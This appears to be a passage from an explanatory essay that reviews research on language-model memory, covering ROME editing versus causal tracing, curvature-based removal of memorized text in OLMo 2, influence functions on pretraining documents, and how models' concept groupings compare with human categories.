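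Hase and colleagues found that tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit at a given layer would succeed. They tested 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME changed the answer to the original prompt almost perfectly at nearly every layer they tried, including for facts that tracing located elsewhere.

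A further experiment made the editing task as similar to tracing as possible, by adding the same noise and training the model to give the correct answer anyway. Editing success was then related to the tracing results, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using those results to choose the layer.

One possible explanation is that each layer adds to the output of the layers before it, so an edit can outweigh a fact without removing it. In that case, a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored. The result means that a fact doesn't have a single record that somebody can find and replace, though it doesn't refute the idea of key-value memories.

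### Removing what only a few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorized text from general ability without locating any particular text. They used the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A memorized passage has high curvature in some directions, because a small change to the weights breaks the recitation. But these directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature can be low when averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every text. Their averages are 0.1 and 1.

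Directions with low average curvature should therefore include those that only a few texts use. Merullo and colleagues estimated the curvature of OLMo 2 7B from about 20 million tokens of text. In three of the model's 32 layers, they rewrote the feed-forward weight matrices as sums of simple pieces and ranked the pieces by curvature. They kept the top pieces that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

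| Task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The model could recite 99.9% of a set of passages from its training corpus before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. For famous historical quotations, the share fell to 16.1%. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It dropped by 78% on questions such as who leads a given company and hardly changed on questions about countries' largest cities. This ordering by frequency is approximate, because it comes from an older model with different training data.

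The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity rose from 19.04 to 22.84, an increase of about 0.26 bits per token, so a compressor built on the edited model would produce files about 6% longer. Its logical reasoning was as good as before, so a model can get worse at compression without getting worse at reasoning, even though loss and benchmark scores are correlated across released models.

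Surprisingly, the edit harmed arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the model had memorized its sums or uses a precise method that depends on a few rarely used directions. The second explanation would fit the errors in long additions, which looked like the results of a faulty procedure. A higher score after the edit doesn't always mean better reasoning. In the paper's example of a logic problem that the edited model gets right, the model still treats "False or not True" as true, and a second mistake cancels the first.

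An older editing method had worse side effects. It finds the weights to remove by training on examples of the text the model should forget. It cut recitation of the corpus passages to 6.0%, but the model could still recite 60% of the historical quotations, which weren't among the examples. When given the start of a memorized passage, the edited model often just repeated the word "measure". Its accuracy at sorting words fell from 13.6% to 0.4%. Merullo and colleagues warn that after either edit, further training may bring memorized text back.

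### Which documents an answer depends on

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to estimate how much more probable an answer would become if a given document had counted for slightly more in training. Retraining the model without each document would measure its effect directly, but would take far too much computation. The estimate accounts for the curvature of the loss, because the same push moves the weights further where the loss curves gently than where it curves sharply.

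"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" ranked 5 million training documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their estimated influence on the answers of two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For the 7B model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the 35B model, the figures were 30% and zero. The answers to many of the arithmetic steps were in the 5 million documents, but not in the most influential ones.

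A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question usually influenced its answers to the others, although the numbers were different. Answers to factual questions mostly did not share influential documents. Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in mathematics or in code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line. The models also depended less on any single document when they worked through a problem than when they recalled a fact.

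This is good evidence that working through a problem differs from retrieving an answer, at least for simple mathematics. But the documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on rarer documents that the sample missed, though they think this unlikely for such easy sums. A sum like 7 − 4 = 3 appears in so many documents that no single one may matter much, even if the model has memorized the sum. Merullo and colleagues' sheep problem suggests how both results could hold, since the model still followed the procedure but could no longer do the addition.

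### Robins, penguins and bits

A compressed model of the world should presumably group things sensibly. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compared more than 40 models with people's judgments, from classic 1970s psychology experiments, of how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories such as furniture or birds. It grouped each model's internal representations of the words and measured how well the groups matched people's categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large scored 0.60, more than many far larger models, and word representations from the early 2010s did nearly as well as modern models.

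Shani and colleagues also claim that models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do. Their score for a grouping, where lower is better, is

$$\log_2 n - \frac{1}{n}\sum_c n_c \log_2 n_c + \text{average squared distance to the group's centre},$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $n_c$ the number in group $c$. The first two terms give the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. For eight items in two groups of four, that is 1 bit. All the models' groupings scored better than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour compactness while people keep richer meanings.

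The comparison is unfair to the human categories, though. The models' groups came from k-means, an algorithm that minimizes the average squared distance from each item to its group's centre, and that distance is the last term of the score. The distances were also measured in the model's own representations. Human categories would therefore tend to score worse even if people gave compactness as much weight as any model does.

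Their finding about typical examples doesn't have this problem. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. For most of the models trained on next-token prediction, the similarity between the representations of an example and its category, such as "robin" and "bird", correlated only weakly with such judgments (below 0.2). BERT reached 0.38. But this measures only the similarity between representations, and a model might still answer correctly if asked which bird is more typical.
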